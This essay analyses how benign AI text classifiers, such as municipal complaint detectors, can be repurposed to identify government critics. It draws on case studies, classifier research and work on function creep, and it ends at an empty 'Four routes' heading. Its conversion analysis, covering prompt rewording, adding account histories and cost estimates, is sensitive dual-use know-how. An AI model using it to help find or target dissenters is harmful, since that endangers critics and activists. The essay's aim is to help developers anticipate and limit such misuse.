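# Anticipating how benign-sounding AI capabilities get repurposed for repression

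## How a harmless-sounding task can serve repression

Many AI systems read large amounts of text and pick out the pieces their operator wants. Shops use them to find unhappy customers, and city governments can use them to find broken street lights. A government can also use them to find its critics. Repurposing for repression means that a state takes a system built or sold for a harmless purpose and uses it to find, frighten or punish people who oppose it. Developers who don't want to contribute to this have to judge a product while the harmful use is still hypothetical, and it is not obvious how well they can do that.

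Suppose a city asks a software vendor to flag residents' complaints on social media so that its departments can respond. The vendor's system collects public posts about the city and its services, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can sort text as well as write it) marks the complaints. Each morning the city receives a list of these posts, each with its account name, time, topic and any street the writer mentioned. One post might read, "Third week of brown water on Mill Street and nobody at City Hall picks up the phone." This task, called complaint detection, means sorting texts by whether the writer says that something fell short of their expectations, a definition that comes from linguistics.

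San Francisco does something close to this. Staff at its 311 line, which handles requests for non-emergency services, read messages to the @SF311 account every day and turn the ones they can act on into service requests about graffiti, street lights or general complaints. They processed more than 10,000 in 2024, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *ADM-311 Social Media Monitoring Technology Annual Surveillance Report 2024* (2024). The software cost $4,814 that year and the staff about $900,000. A language model can take over much of the staff's reading and sorting.

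The same morning list can go to two places without the vendor changing anything. A foreman in the water department reads the line about Mill Street to find the street, while a police officer, or an aide to an embarrassed mayor, reads it to find the account name.

In 2026, concerns about the water in Trinidad, a small town in Texas, led to both an investigation and an arrest, with no AI involved. Jennifer Combs wrote on Facebook that she had received reports of people in hospital because of bacteria in the town's water, and she asked neighbours with discoloured water to contact her so that she could pass the findings to the state. Police arrested her on a felony charge of raising a false alarm while the state's environmental regulator was investigating a complaint about the same water, according to *Woman files lawsuit after arrest for Facebook post concerning Trinidad water supply*, by the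 Dallas television station FOX 4. The station has not verified that the water put anyone in hospital, so part of the post may have been wrong, but a grand jury declined to indict her. In FOX 4's *Judge who approved warrant for controversial Trinidad arrest says police department misled*, the judge complains that officers had not told him about other citizens' complaints, which would have helped to explain Combs's post.

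### Capability, label, data and action

The city's request has four parts that can vary independently. The capability is what the system can do with its inputs, regardless of purpose. In this case, it can find posts by dissatisfied people. The task label is the name someone uses to describe or sell that capability. The other two parts are the data the system runs on and the action people take on its output.

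Labels vary most freely, because a tool can be renamed without being changed. Zencity, an Israeli firm, sells American cities a product that gathers and analyses residents' posts and comments. The City of Los Angeles (2021) called it "a social listening tool" that would help officials to address concerns "before they become issues", a phrase that a repair department and a police intelligence unit could both use. The Long Beach Post reported that Long Beach's technology director called the same product a "customized analysis of resident sentiment". CBS News described it more bluntly in the headline *Several Minnesota Cities Using AI Tool To Monitor Residents' Social Media*. San Francisco's officials class ordinary marketing dashboards such as Hootsuite and Sprout Social as "surveillance technology".

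It matters what data the software collects, because someone hunting for critics needs names, while a repair crew needs little more than a location. Under the City and County of San Francisco's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2024), which covers 28 departments, the software may collect names, dates of birth, locations, and marital and employment status from people's profiles. A vendor could remove most of that. But a city that wants to reply to residents has to know which account to reply to, so even the harmless purpose requires some way to identify the writer.

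The action that follows depends heavily on who receives the output, and the same San Francisco policy treats departments differently. It lists the 311 line among the departments that share no data with anyone. The airport passes names, organisations and posts to the city police, and to outside bodies such as the FBI when an incident or potential threat occurs. All departments must keep to the authorised uses and must not unlawfully discriminate by political opinion. An exception also allows sharing with law enforcement in emergencies, or where law enforcement requires the data to investigate or prosecute. On its face, that wording would cover an investigation like the one in Trinidad.

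But police access alone is not repression. Long Beach sent its Zencity reports to 92 users in 14 departments, including Public Works, Water, Police and the City Prosecutor's office. In Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, a police community engagement officer oversees the contract. He said the aim was to improve the department's messaging and raise trust. Neither news report describes officials using the product against a critic.

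### What counts as repression

Repression is coercion or intimidation by a state, or on its behalf, to stop people from criticising, organising or exercising their rights. Scholars disagree about what else the term covers. In *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), the political scientist Christian Davenport follows an older definition by Robert Goldstein: actual or threatened physical sanctions against a person or organisation within the state's territory, meant to burden the target and to deter activities or beliefs that officials see as a challenge. Davenport excludes the policing of theft and violent crime. In *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, Earl, Maher and Pan use a broader definition, which includes anything that is intended to make activism or protest more burdensome or has that effect.

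A definition based on coercion or intimidation falls between these two. It covers an officer who visits a resident to warn her about her posts, even if he doesn't threaten physical harm. It also covers agents who threaten an exile abroad, a case Davenport's definition excludes because it is limited to the state's own territory. A water department that reads the complaint about Mill Street and does nothing is doing its job badly, but it isn't repressing anyone. A city that collects posts only to make repairs, but makes residents nervous about writing them, is harder to classify. This could count as repression under Earl and colleagues' wording if it made activism harder, but not under a definition that requires an intent to silence people.

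None of these definitions restricts repression to dictatorships. Davenport reports that almost all studies find that democratic institutions reduce repression, partly because voters can remove officials who go too far. But some of the later work he reviews finds this effect only above a high threshold of democracy, with no difference between regimes below it, and finds that countries tend to repress more while they are democratising. He also notes that every statistical study of the matter has found that authorities respond to political conflict with repression.

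Davenport's *State Repression and the Domestic Democratic Peace* opens with two cases. Rwanda's government closed a leading human rights organisation in 2004, after the country's first elections, although the group had survived civil war, genocide and dictatorship. The United States detained, interviewed or registered thousands of people after the attacks of September 2001, and public resistance grew when officials drafted a second round of powers. Repression can also be local. Earl and her co-authors reviewed 192 studies, and Scientific American pointed out that the actors in them included local police forces. In October 2026, Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* found that both democratic and authoritarian governments were using technology, including social media intelligence, to stifle dissent. The vendor in the example therefore has less reason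 to worry about a democratic customer, but still has reason to ask questions.

### Three questions about prediction

The question of whether developers can predict repressive use combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the system could serve repression at all, how likely someone is to use it that way, and whether anyone can foresee the particular buyer or the moment when a use becomes repressive.

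Before selling a system, a developer can test whether it could serve repression by feeding it posts that criticise officials and counting how many it flags. Even a spreadsheet can serve repression, so the developer also needs to measure how much the system helps. The developer can estimate how likely repressive use is from what governments have done with comparable tools, but this gives at best a rate across many buyers. To predict whether a particular customer will use the system this way, the developer would need to know that customer's intentions, including ones the customer has not formed yet.

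The Trinidad case shows that some aspects of repression are much easier to predict than others. A vendor in 2025 could have shown that a complaint detector would catch posts like the one Combs wrote. With some effort, the vendor might also have estimated how often American police arrest people over such posts. But nobody could have predicted the town, which has fewer than 800 people, or the month.

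*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, describes 21 risks, including "Illegitimate surveillance and censorship". It illustrates this risk with an invented exchange in which a user asks a language model to flag any content in a text that criticises the government, and the model does so.

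Their argument was about cost. Sifting the data from mass surveillance had once taken millions of human analysts. With a language model, an operator can build an accurate classifier for a specific type of text from only a few examples, and political dissent could be one such type. Finding dissenters then becomes cheaper, and so does censoring them. People who expect surveillance may also begin to censor themselves. As evidence that the technique worked, Weidinger and colleagues pointed to content moderation, where language models were proactively detecting up to 95 per cent of the hate speech that social networks removed. (That is a share of what the networks removed; it says nothing about the hate speech they missed.)

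They marked the risk as "anticipated" rather than "observed" and called for further analysis of how likely it was and when it would be a significant concern. They made that call in identical words for disinformation, fraud and malicious code, so it expresses no special doubt about surveillance. In effect, they addressed whether the misuse was possible, left open how likely it was, and did not try to say which buyers would do it.

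Their example also differs from the city's request in that the user states the political purpose outright, while the city asks for complaints without mentioning criticism of the government. But because the city supplies the water, complaints about the water are criticisms of the government.

Evidence of people trying to build such tools has since appeared. OpenAI (2025) reported in February that it had banned a cluster of accounts, probably from China, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for social media monitoring tools that ran on other companies' models. The operators claimed that their AI assistant collected real-time reports on anti-China protests in Western countries for the Chinese authorities, according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025). OpenAI later banned another user, who wanted promotional materials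 and project plans for a tool purportedly for a government client. These cases are good evidence that people try to design and sell monitoring tools, but weaker evidence that the tools are used, because the government customers appear only in the operators' own claims and such users typically did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself.

### Euphemism, deception and gradual change

The user in the later OpenAI case was promoting a "social media listening tool", which is almost word for word what Los Angeles called Zencity. Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* describes the tool as a "probe" for searching X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for political, ethnic or religious content of the operator's choosing. If that description is right, the label was a euphemism from the start. The maker and the customer would both have known what the tool was for,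 and an outsider could have learned it from the specification but not from the name.

Deliberate deception by a buyer is harder to detect. The city in the example might tell its vendor that the system is for fixing potholes, while the mayor's office intends to use it to find out who is organising against the mayor. The specification might look innocent. Sometimes it will include a feature that fixing potholes doesn't require, such as a ranking of the residents who complain most often, and a vendor who notices can ask about it. A patient buyer would leave the ranking out and produce it later by counting how often each name appears in the exported list.

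The use of a tool can change gradually without anyone lying about it. Long Beach began using Zencity in February 2020, after its officials had seen other Californian cities use it to understand what residents were talking about. When the pandemic came, the city bought the product under emergency powers, without a public decision by the council. Officials used it to follow opinion on mask mandates and vaccines. They also analysed more than 40,000 online interactions about a restaurant whose owner had defied the rules by staying open and later faced criminal charges. Objectors outnumbered her supporters by 3.5 to one, and the city, in Zencity's own account, "pushed forward confidently". The Long Beach Post does not report that officials singled out anyone for commenting. Still, within about a year, officials had gained confidence from a tool for gauging the public mood to enforce the rules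 against a named person. Karen Gullo of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that such monitoring can easily degenerate into targeting individuals, activists and journalists.

Function creep usually means the spread of a system or its data beyond the original use in a way that is open to objection, so a new use alone does not qualify. San Francisco authorises its departments to use monitoring software to publish content, communicate with the public about news and services, and analyse their outreach. The list does not explicitly include turning a post into a repair order, but 311 staff do this thousands of times a year and reported no complaints from the community about the software. Long Beach is a less comfortable case. Zencity could not have learned about the restaurant dispute by questioning the city's officials at the time of sale, in February 2020, because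 the dispute had not begun.

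## Testing whether two tasks are technically the same

Before a sale, a vendor can work out how much of its product a customer would have to change to use it against critics, even though the vendor can't foresee its customers' future disputes. Two tasks are equivalent to the degree that one system can do both with little or no change. Conversion work is the data, code, skill and money needed to get from one task to the other. A vendor can estimate the equivalence and the conversion work without knowing anything about the buyer.

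To apply this test to the city's request, the vendor crosses out the label "complaint detection" and writes down what goes into the system, what comes out and who receives it. The input is public posts, the output is the morning list with its account names, and the recipients are staff in several departments. The vendor then describes a specific harmful use in the same terms, such as a police officer receiving a list of people who have criticised the mayor. Each difference between the two descriptions is something someone would have to change before the city's system could be used that way.

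The two tasks hardly differ here. In the harmful use, the list goes to a different officer, who may want to separate posts about the mayor from posts about the water. The vendor should repeat the comparison for several harmful uses, because a product can be close to one and far from another. The same system would need much more work, for example, to predict who will come to a protest next week.

The most demanding change on the list decides the grade:

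| What has to change | In complaint detection | Conversion work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reader of the output | A police officer opens the list that the water department reads | A login or a forwarded email |
| The data or the instruction | The operator feeds in posts about an election, or asks for criticism of the mayor | A new search term or a rewritten sentence |
| Added parts | The operator matches flagged accounts to legal names, home addresses or a watchlist | Other databases and some programming |
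| The model itself | An engineer retrains the detector to recognise calls to protest | Labelled examples, computing time and expertise |

The order is only a rough guide to difficulty. Matching accounts to a watchlist takes a few lines of code if the system keeps account names, but it may be harder than retraining the model if the vendor has deleted them.

### What a complaint detector picks up

*Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) was the first extensive analysis of complaints in computational linguistics, although researchers had already trained software to recognise them. It defines complaints by a breached expectation, which separates them from mere negative sentiment. A customer who writes that a necklace ordered over a week ago still hasn't arrived is complaining, even if the message says nothing harsh about the shop. "You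 suck" is negative but isn't a complaint, because it doesn't mention any expectation.

The researchers collected 1,971 tweets that 93 customer-support accounts had answered. Two of the researchers labelled every tweet by hand and found 1,232 complaints. The team also sorted the accounts into nine domains, such as food, cars and transport. Most of the accounts belonged to companies, but the list also includes India's railway ministry, the Philadelphia region's public transport authority and Britain's tax authority, which is under "services" with the phone and electricity companies. The researchers drew equally from each account, so these three public bodies had answered about 60 of the tweets.

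Their best model reached a macro F1 of 79. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are complaints, with recall, the share of complaints that the system finds. Macro F1 averages the score for complaints with the score for everything else. A perfect system would score 100, and one that never flags anything would score 39 on this data, which included another 1,478 random tweets. Ready-made sentiment models scored 60 at best, so the detector had learned something more specific than negative sentiment.

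The definition doesn't depend on who breached the writer's expectation, so the detector is correct to flag a complaint about a ministry as well as one about a shop. Many harmful uses therefore require no change except in who reads the results.

Some systems already produce their output for the government. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, describes software that sorts and routes citizens' appeals inside a government office. On Russian-language appeals, a language model identified the type of appeal with 82 per cent accuracy, against 67 per cent for individual human operators, and average handling time fell from 22.5 minutes to 10.25. *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025) tested five models on South African posts in English, Sepedi and Setswana about topics handled by ten government departments. The aim was to help the departments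 find and fix problems, and combining the models' answers brought classification errors below 1 per cent. Both projects have plainly useful purposes, but an official who wanted to go after the people complaining, as officials in China have done with petitioners, would not need an engineer to redirect the output.

### Moving the detector to new subjects

A customer may also use the detector on posts about another subject. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues measured how well this works by training a model on tweets from one domain and testing it on another, though their goal was to build better detectors, not to study misuse. If a model trained only on complaints about clothes can find complaints about trains, nobody has to label tweets about trains, which removes most of the work of converting the detector.

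This experiment was scored with ROC AUC instead of F1. ROC AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model scores a randomly chosen complaint above a randomly chosen non-complaint, so random guessing would get 50. On transport tweets, a model trained only on food got 54.1, barely better than guessing. One trained only on services got 74.2, and one trained on all eight other domains got 76.8. For each of the nine domains, training on all eight others scored higher (70.3 to 88.2) than training on any one of them. Part of this is due to the amount of training data, since the food domain had only 130 tweets. Still, a vendor with many kinds of customer will tend to end up with a detector that works on subjects it wasn't trained on.

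In a related experiment, this time scored in F1, a model trained only on transport tweets got 56.4. Adding tweets from the other domains raised this to 73.4. Clothing was the exception, where outside data lowered the score from 76.2 to 71.1, perhaps because so many clothing complaints are about returns and missing stock.

Jin and Aletras (2020), in *Complaint Identification in Social Media with Transformer Networks*, used the same tweets to train BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. Macro F1 rose to 87. Training on all the other domains again beat training on any single one in all nine cases, with F1 scores from 77.5 to 88.2. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2019 scores because the two tables use different measures. Jin and Aletras also report F1 scores for the older method, but in these, training on all the other domains usually does worse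 than training on one, the reverse of the 2019 result. Both studies support the finding that complaints have a lot in common whatever they are about.

Neither study had a domain for politics, so neither measured how well a detector of complaints about a service picks up criticism of a mayor. A vendor can measure this by labelling a few hundred posts about officials, testing the unchanged detector on some of them, retraining it on the rest, and testing it again on the first set. If retraining barely improves the score, the detector needed little modification for the new task.

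Developers sometimes advertise this kind of flexibility. In *An Iterative Approach for Identifying Complaint Based Tweets in Social Media Platforms*, Anand, Gautam and colleagues (2020) built a detector for transport complaints, starting from a list of words common on a transport forum. They wrote that others could extend the method to new fields by changing the word lists. They meant this to help other researchers, but it is also an accurate estimate of the work needed to repurpose the detector.

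### Changing the instruction

With a general-purpose model, the operator doesn't need labelled tweets. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, had GPT-3.5 classify tweets from the 2019 collection using a short instruction and no training. GPT-3.5 scored a macro F1 of 88.7, against 88.6 for a large version of BERT trained on the collection. Classifying the 690 test tweets cost less than ten cents. At that price, 100,000 posts of similar length would cost under $15.

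The result somewhat overstates GPT-3.5's ability. The score fell to 84.1 when the instruction came after the tweet instead of before it, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen the tweets during training. The trained BERT did better on four of their six tasks. But GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, had already matched a purpose-built complaint detector.

Mu and colleagues also tried replacing the word "complaint" in the instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human complaint labels on 87 per cent of tweets when the replacement was "grievance" and on 80 per cent when it was "criticism". Some of the disagreement must come from real differences in meaning, since not all criticism is complaint. But the words overlap enough that an operator who asks the model to find one will also find much of the other.

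An instruction can also specify whose point of view the model should take. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) used a language model to rate the events described in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, as positive, neutral or negative from the Chinese government's perspective, in order to study how users behave when a post is politically risky. A censor could use the same instruction to decide which posts to look at, much as Weidinger and colleagues had imagined. A company that hosts a model may train it to refuse such requests, but that safeguard is separate from the capability.

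Instructions work less well when the categories are subtle. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) covers grievance detection in five languages for security purposes, because analysts treat grievance as a possible warning sign of violence. Tian and Rizoiu looked for 22 such signs, including desperation, planning and weaponry, and found at least one in 12.9 per cent of randomly drawn sentences. They scored systems by average precision, which is higher when true cases are ranked above the rest and has a maximum of 1. A language model given only instructions got 0.248, slightly better than a weighted word list at 0.214. A smaller model trained on human labels got 0.401. Tian and Rizoiu warn that a high score is not evidence of intent or dangerousness.

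An even larger gap appeared in a German competition on harmful content. One task was to sort tweets from a right-wing extremist network into legitimate criticism of the government, illegal agitation, calls to overthrow the state, and none of these. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning system. The strongest model the team tried scored 36 points lower with a carefully optimised instruction than after training. Even the winning combination of nine trained models reached a macro F1 of only 71.63.

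This is good evidence that some tasks still take work to convert. It is less reassuring about repression, because much of the difficulty lay in telling apart classes that share a tone and a target, and the two illegal classes were very rare, with 196 examples among nearly 16,000 labelled tweets. A government that wants to silence both lawful criticism and illegal agitation doesn't need to distinguish them as a court does. The competition also shows how a protective purpose can produce a dangerous output. The system has to recognise legitimate critics in order to leave them alone, and "criticism" was one of its labels. Steigerwald and colleagues call such classifiers dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful applications, and write that their own should support moderation and investigations without targeting individuals.

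### Adding parts and retraining

A single post often reveals little about its writer's politics. In *Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse*, Sucu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to judge from one political forum post whether its writer was on the left or the right. The models were correct 34 to 42.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a summary of the writer's earlier posts, including whom the writer tended to support or criticise, accuracy rose by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points, to 74 per cent at best. Guessing between two answers should be right about half the time, so the starting scores are strangely low and the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Ten to twenty well-chosen posts per writer gave nearly the full benefit.

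The added part in this case is the account's history. A complaint system that stores posts under account names for a year already has that history, even if no one intends to use it. If the system stores only the topic and the street, someone would have to gather the posts again to get the history.

Other parts come from ordinary product development. Singh, Shreya and colleagues (2025), in *Talk, Snap, Complain*, trained a system on 2,004 conversations with Apple's support staff to grade each complaint by severity, from no explicit reproach through disapproval and blame to accusation. A company can use these grades to decide which cases to escalate. If the grades were attached to names, a city could also use them to rank residents by how harshly they accuse it. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues planned to identify the target of each complaint and the complainers' social background, and suggested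 studying complaints as a way to predict political stance in elections. Anand and colleagues planned to add demographic features. None of these researchers was trying to help a police force, but each addition would make it easier to find a particular kind of critic. A vendor could therefore start with its own development plans to learn which parts its product still lacks for repression.

Retraining used to be the strongest obstacle, and for some tasks it still is. The German team trained 469 models, using roughly 4,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A less ambitious project needs far less. In *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, Pera and Aiello (2025) built a detector for activism from 369 hand-labelled Reddit comments, supplemented with machine-generated examples and similar comments from the same discussions. It distinguishes four levels of participation: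 naming a shared problem or proposing a solution, urging others to act, intending to act, and reporting that one has acted. The lowest level also includes assigning blame, which brings it close to a complaint.

Pera and Aiello's best model got modest macro F1 scores of 71 at telling participation from everything else and 52 at telling the levels of participation apart. But they made their data and models public to help other researchers, so someone who wants this detector can download it instead of retraining a model. The work needed to convert a tool depends on what other people have already published, so a vendor's estimate of that work can go out of date even if its own product doesn't change.

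### What the error rates mean

Two tasks can be technically the same while the system's mistakes have very different consequences. Suppose the city collects 100,000 posts, and 2 per cent of them complain about officials. Jin and Aletras reported that their BERT model missed 15.22 per cent of complaints and wrongly flagged 10.25 per cent of other tweets. At those rates, the system would find 1,696 of the 2,000 complaints and miss 304. It would also flag 10,045 of the other 98,000 posts. Precision is the share of all flags that are right:

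1,696 / (1,696 + 10,045) ≈ 0.14

In the city, only about one flag in seven is correct. On the researchers' own data, the same error rates make 82 per cent of flags correct, because 36 per cent of those tweets were complaints. The base rate, meaning how common complaints about officials are in the whole group, is lower in the city, so even a small error rate on everything else produces more wrong flags than right ones.

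Some of the 98,000 other posts would be complaints about late parcels and broken phones, and the detector would flag most of those as well. The calculation treats all of these posts as free of complaints, so it overstates the detector's accuracy. But a newer model might make fewer mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the other posts and still found as many complaints, 63 per cent of its flags would be right.

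For planning repairs, one correct flag in seven may be good enough. If Mill Street has forty flags this week and most streets have three or four, the foreman sends someone to look, and it doesn't matter which of the forty posts were real complaints. Wrong flags scattered across the city raise the count everywhere, so Mill Street still stands out, and when they do mislead the foreman, the result is a wasted trip.

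Errors don't average out in this way when the output is a list of names. Each flag identifies an account. If every post came from a different person, the list would include 10,045 people who had not complained about officials, so a conscientious police chief would refuse to act on it.

A repressive mayor could still find the detector useful. His staff would have to read 11,741 posts instead of 100,000, and they could discard the wrongly flagged ones by hand. If they didn't, most of the harm would fall on the people they wrongly visited, and those people's neighbours might become more careful about what they post. The mayor has some reason to care about accuracy, because if the police bother people who never criticised him, keeping quiet no longer protects anyone. But that is a reason to check the list before using it, which now takes much less work. A vendor therefore can't assume that a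 detector is too inaccurate to be dangerous.

The mistakes may also depend on how directly people write. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) tested four language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is for or against a target, or neither. When the text was fairly direct, the models answered "against" too often. When they had to infer the writer's view, for instance a view of a politician from a tweet about a policy, they increasingly answered "neither". GPT-4o-mini was right about 86 per cent of the time on fairly easy texts but less than 40 per cent on the hardest. The stronger models made fewer mistakes overall but showed the same pattern. A police force relying on such a model would wrongly list as critics some people who had spoken plainly, and would miss critics who used irony or hints.

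### Whether everything is dual use

One can object that a vendor learns nothing from this test if every product fails it. With enough retraining, any program that sorts text can sort it by political opinion, and turning a spam filter into a filter for dissent takes only some labelled examples. General-purpose models strengthen the objection because a user can switch them between many text tasks by changing one sentence of the prompt.

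The objection has much less force if the vendor uses the test to compare several designs for the same product, though it would be decisive if the test had to end in a yes or a no. Suppose the vendor could use the same detector to offer the city a weekly count of complaints for each street, the morning list with account names, or the morning list with each account's past posts and a severity grade. A police officer who received only the counts would have to collect the posts and sort them again to find out who wrote them. The morning list would give the officer the account names at once, and the last design would also show which residents complain most and how angrily.

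The vendor should then ask how much harm each design adds by letting the customer do things that would otherwise be difficult. A police force that can have 100,000 posts sorted for $15 gains little from one more classifier. It may gain a good deal from a steady supply of posts, a year of stored history, and accounts already matched to addresses. So the objection is largely right about classifiers, especially when general-purpose models are cheap. It is much weaker against whole products, because they differ greatly in what they collect, keep and show.

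This comparison also depends on where the customer will use the designs. Counting complaints by street hides who complained in a large city, but in a town as small as Trinidad, a single complaint from a short street could identify the person almost as well as a name would.

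## Finding the routes by which uses change

A technical comparison describes a product on the day of the sale, but the city may keep it for ten years. In that time other departments will ask for the morning list, someone may connect it to other records, and voters may elect a different mayor. Scholars disagree about what causes such changes, and each explanation suggests a different question for a vendor to ask before signing the contract.

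### Koops's definition of function creep

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none examined the concept. He defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

A system's proper activity is its agreed job. The city's detector could find the mayor's critics from the first day, but function creep happens only when somebody uses it that way. A transformative change is a change in kind. Adding a neighbouring suburb to the city's morning list only makes the list longer, but adding a column showing how often each resident complains turns a list about streets into a list about people. "Imperceptibly" means that people don't notice the difference in kind as it happens. "Therewith contestable" means that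 this gives them grounds to object, since they never had the chance to discuss the change, though they might still decide that it was a good one.

Suppose the city first adds account names so that staff can reply to residents. A few months later, 311 staff ask for a count of each account's complaints so they can give frequent complainers a single contact person. The next winter, the police want to know who is likely to be angry at a council meeting about water rates, and somebody forwards them the count. Each step is a small extension of the one before and has a decent reason behind it, but together they give the city a register of critics that nobody decided to create.

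Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by this lack of a decision. Innovation can change a system just as much, but Koops explains that people speak of creep when nobody has sufficiently acknowledged that the change needs discussion. A vendor can therefore ask which changes the customer could make without seeking anyone's permission or telling the residents. In the example, the customer could make all of the changes this way.

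The definition leaves out changes that everybody notices. If the council voted in public to send the police a list of the mayor's critics, that would be repression, but hardly function creep in Koops's sense. The definition also depends on how the customer words the system's purpose. A city that buys the detector "to support municipal operations" can give the list to almost anyone and still claim that the system is serving its stated purpose.

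Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that definitions like Koops's make creep look like an exception. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be adaptable, so new uses are part of their normal operation, and that whoever has power over a system also decides what counts as its purpose. He is probably right that new uses are common, since it takes so little to redirect a complaint detector. But Koops's definition doesn't require creep to be rare, and Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, assumes that creep will recur. It calls for operators to regularly assess what the system is doing, argue openly about whether a change fits its purpose, and limit the change if necessary.

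Kornweitz also describes a case that the definition can't cover. The UN's World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data, and the system hadn't changed. Similarly, a vendor known for its police contracts could frighten a city's residents before any officer had opened the list.

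A gradual shift within the official purpose is also easy to miss. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that the concept of function creep explains systems that take on more than their original job, but not systems that keep the same job and lean increasingly in one direction. It proposes comparing a system's profile at successive points. The city could go on "responding to residents" for years while its responses shifted from mending pipes to visiting the people who complained about them. To detect this, the vendor or the city could record every few months what share of flagged posts led to a repair and what share led an official to contact the writer.

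### What drives the change

One view, technological determinism, is that technologies spread by a logic of their own and society adapts to them. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, associate this view with Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964) and Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Applied to surveillance, it implies that cameras moved from banks to shops and streets because nothing stopped them, and that only a system's failure to spread needs explaining. A vendor who takes this view seriously will assume that every department will eventually want the complaint list, and will ask what would stop them from getting it.

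Social constructionists attribute the change to people instead. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) studied forensic DNA databases, mainly Norway's, which had expanded considerably in September 2008. They argue, in Bøge and Lauritsen's summary, that creep occurs because users are creative, because surveillance technologies are open to different interpretations, and because the "moral terrain" shifts once a technology is in place. In the city, for example, officials who have spent a year reading residents' posts by name might no longer see reading them for one more reason as much of a step. On this account, the vendor should ask who else works for the city and what problem the list would solve for them.

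Bøge and Lauritsen think that it takes more than creative users to change how a technology is used. They say someone also has to bring together people, laws, techniques and data that each have to fit, which can be hard work. They illustrate this with two stories about Denmark's DNA database.

The Danish police began using the database in 2000 to investigate serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. In six years of political debate beforehand, nobody had mentioned burglary, and the law did not allow the police to register known burglars. But the island of Bornholm had what its police called an epidemic of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars often left behind. The law also had a loophole that allowed the police to register unidentified traces from any crime scene.

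The Bornholm police collected the cigarette butts and bottles, had the national police store the DNA profiles, and compared them with blood samples from people charged with burglary. Early in 2001, one suspect's DNA matched four traces, and the suspect eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Most other police districts copied the method, and Copenhagen's police adapted it to link drug dealers to the stalls they abandoned during raids. By 2004 the database held more unidentified burglary profiles than all other profiles combined, and in 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too.

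The second case developed much more slowly. Seven European countries agreed in 2005 to let their police forces search each other's DNA databases, and the EU later planned a network of all its members for August 2011. Some countries had no database, others had incompatible software, and the profiles overlapped so little that searches risked false matches. When Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017, the network still worked only in part, and Denmark had not fully joined.

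The delays count against the idea that surveillance spreads by itself, since governments wanted this network and still couldn't get it running on time. The burglary case is more ambiguous. It took a particular police force with a particular problem to find the loophole, but once the technique had worked, nearly everyone adopted it, much as a determinist would expect. Bøge and Lauritsen's account is useful to a vendor because it makes a vague worry specific. The vendor can list what the police would still need in order to use the complaint list against critics, and check how much of it the city already has.

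### What the developer can see and change after the sale

These accounts barely cover the developer's role once the product is in use. Aho (2025) argues in *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility* that internet connections now let designers watch how people use a product and alter it remotely, so users no longer decide its uses by themselves.

One of his examples is a series of Nintendo fighting games. In the 2001 game, players found a glitch that let their characters slide across the screen, and using it became part of expert play. The game came on a disc, so Nintendo could remove the trick only from its next game, in 2008. The 2014 version sent usage data to the company by default, and in less than three years Nintendo issued 14 updates that corrected glitches and adjusted characters.

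A vendor that runs the complaint detector on its own servers could also see that someone in the police department had begun to log in, or that a user had searched for the mayor's name, and it could switch off the account or the search. A vendor that installs the software on the city's computers and leaves would see none of this. So one question for the vendor is what it will be able to observe and change a year after the sale.

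Aho's argument is weaker for surveillance products than for games. His other cases are social media and humanitarian aid, so none of them involves a government customer that can refuse to let the designer watch. The vendor also can't track the list once someone exports it. And the designers Aho describes steer people towards whatever benefits the designers. Social media companies, for example, let new habits spread if they increase engagement. If the police department's logins bring in extra revenue, the vendor has a reason to keep them active.

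David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Before the sale, the vendor can leave account names out of the list by editing a specification. Three years later, removing them is harder because the 311 staff use them to reply to residents and the mayor's office has built its weekly report on them.

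Remote updates make the dilemma less severe, because the vendor learns about new uses sooner and can alter the software more cheaply. They don't reduce the customer's dependence on the product or the vendor's dependence on the customer. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to correct. A vendor following this advice would look for choices that are easy to change now but will be hard to change later, such as whether to store names and how long to keep old posts.

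### Four routes

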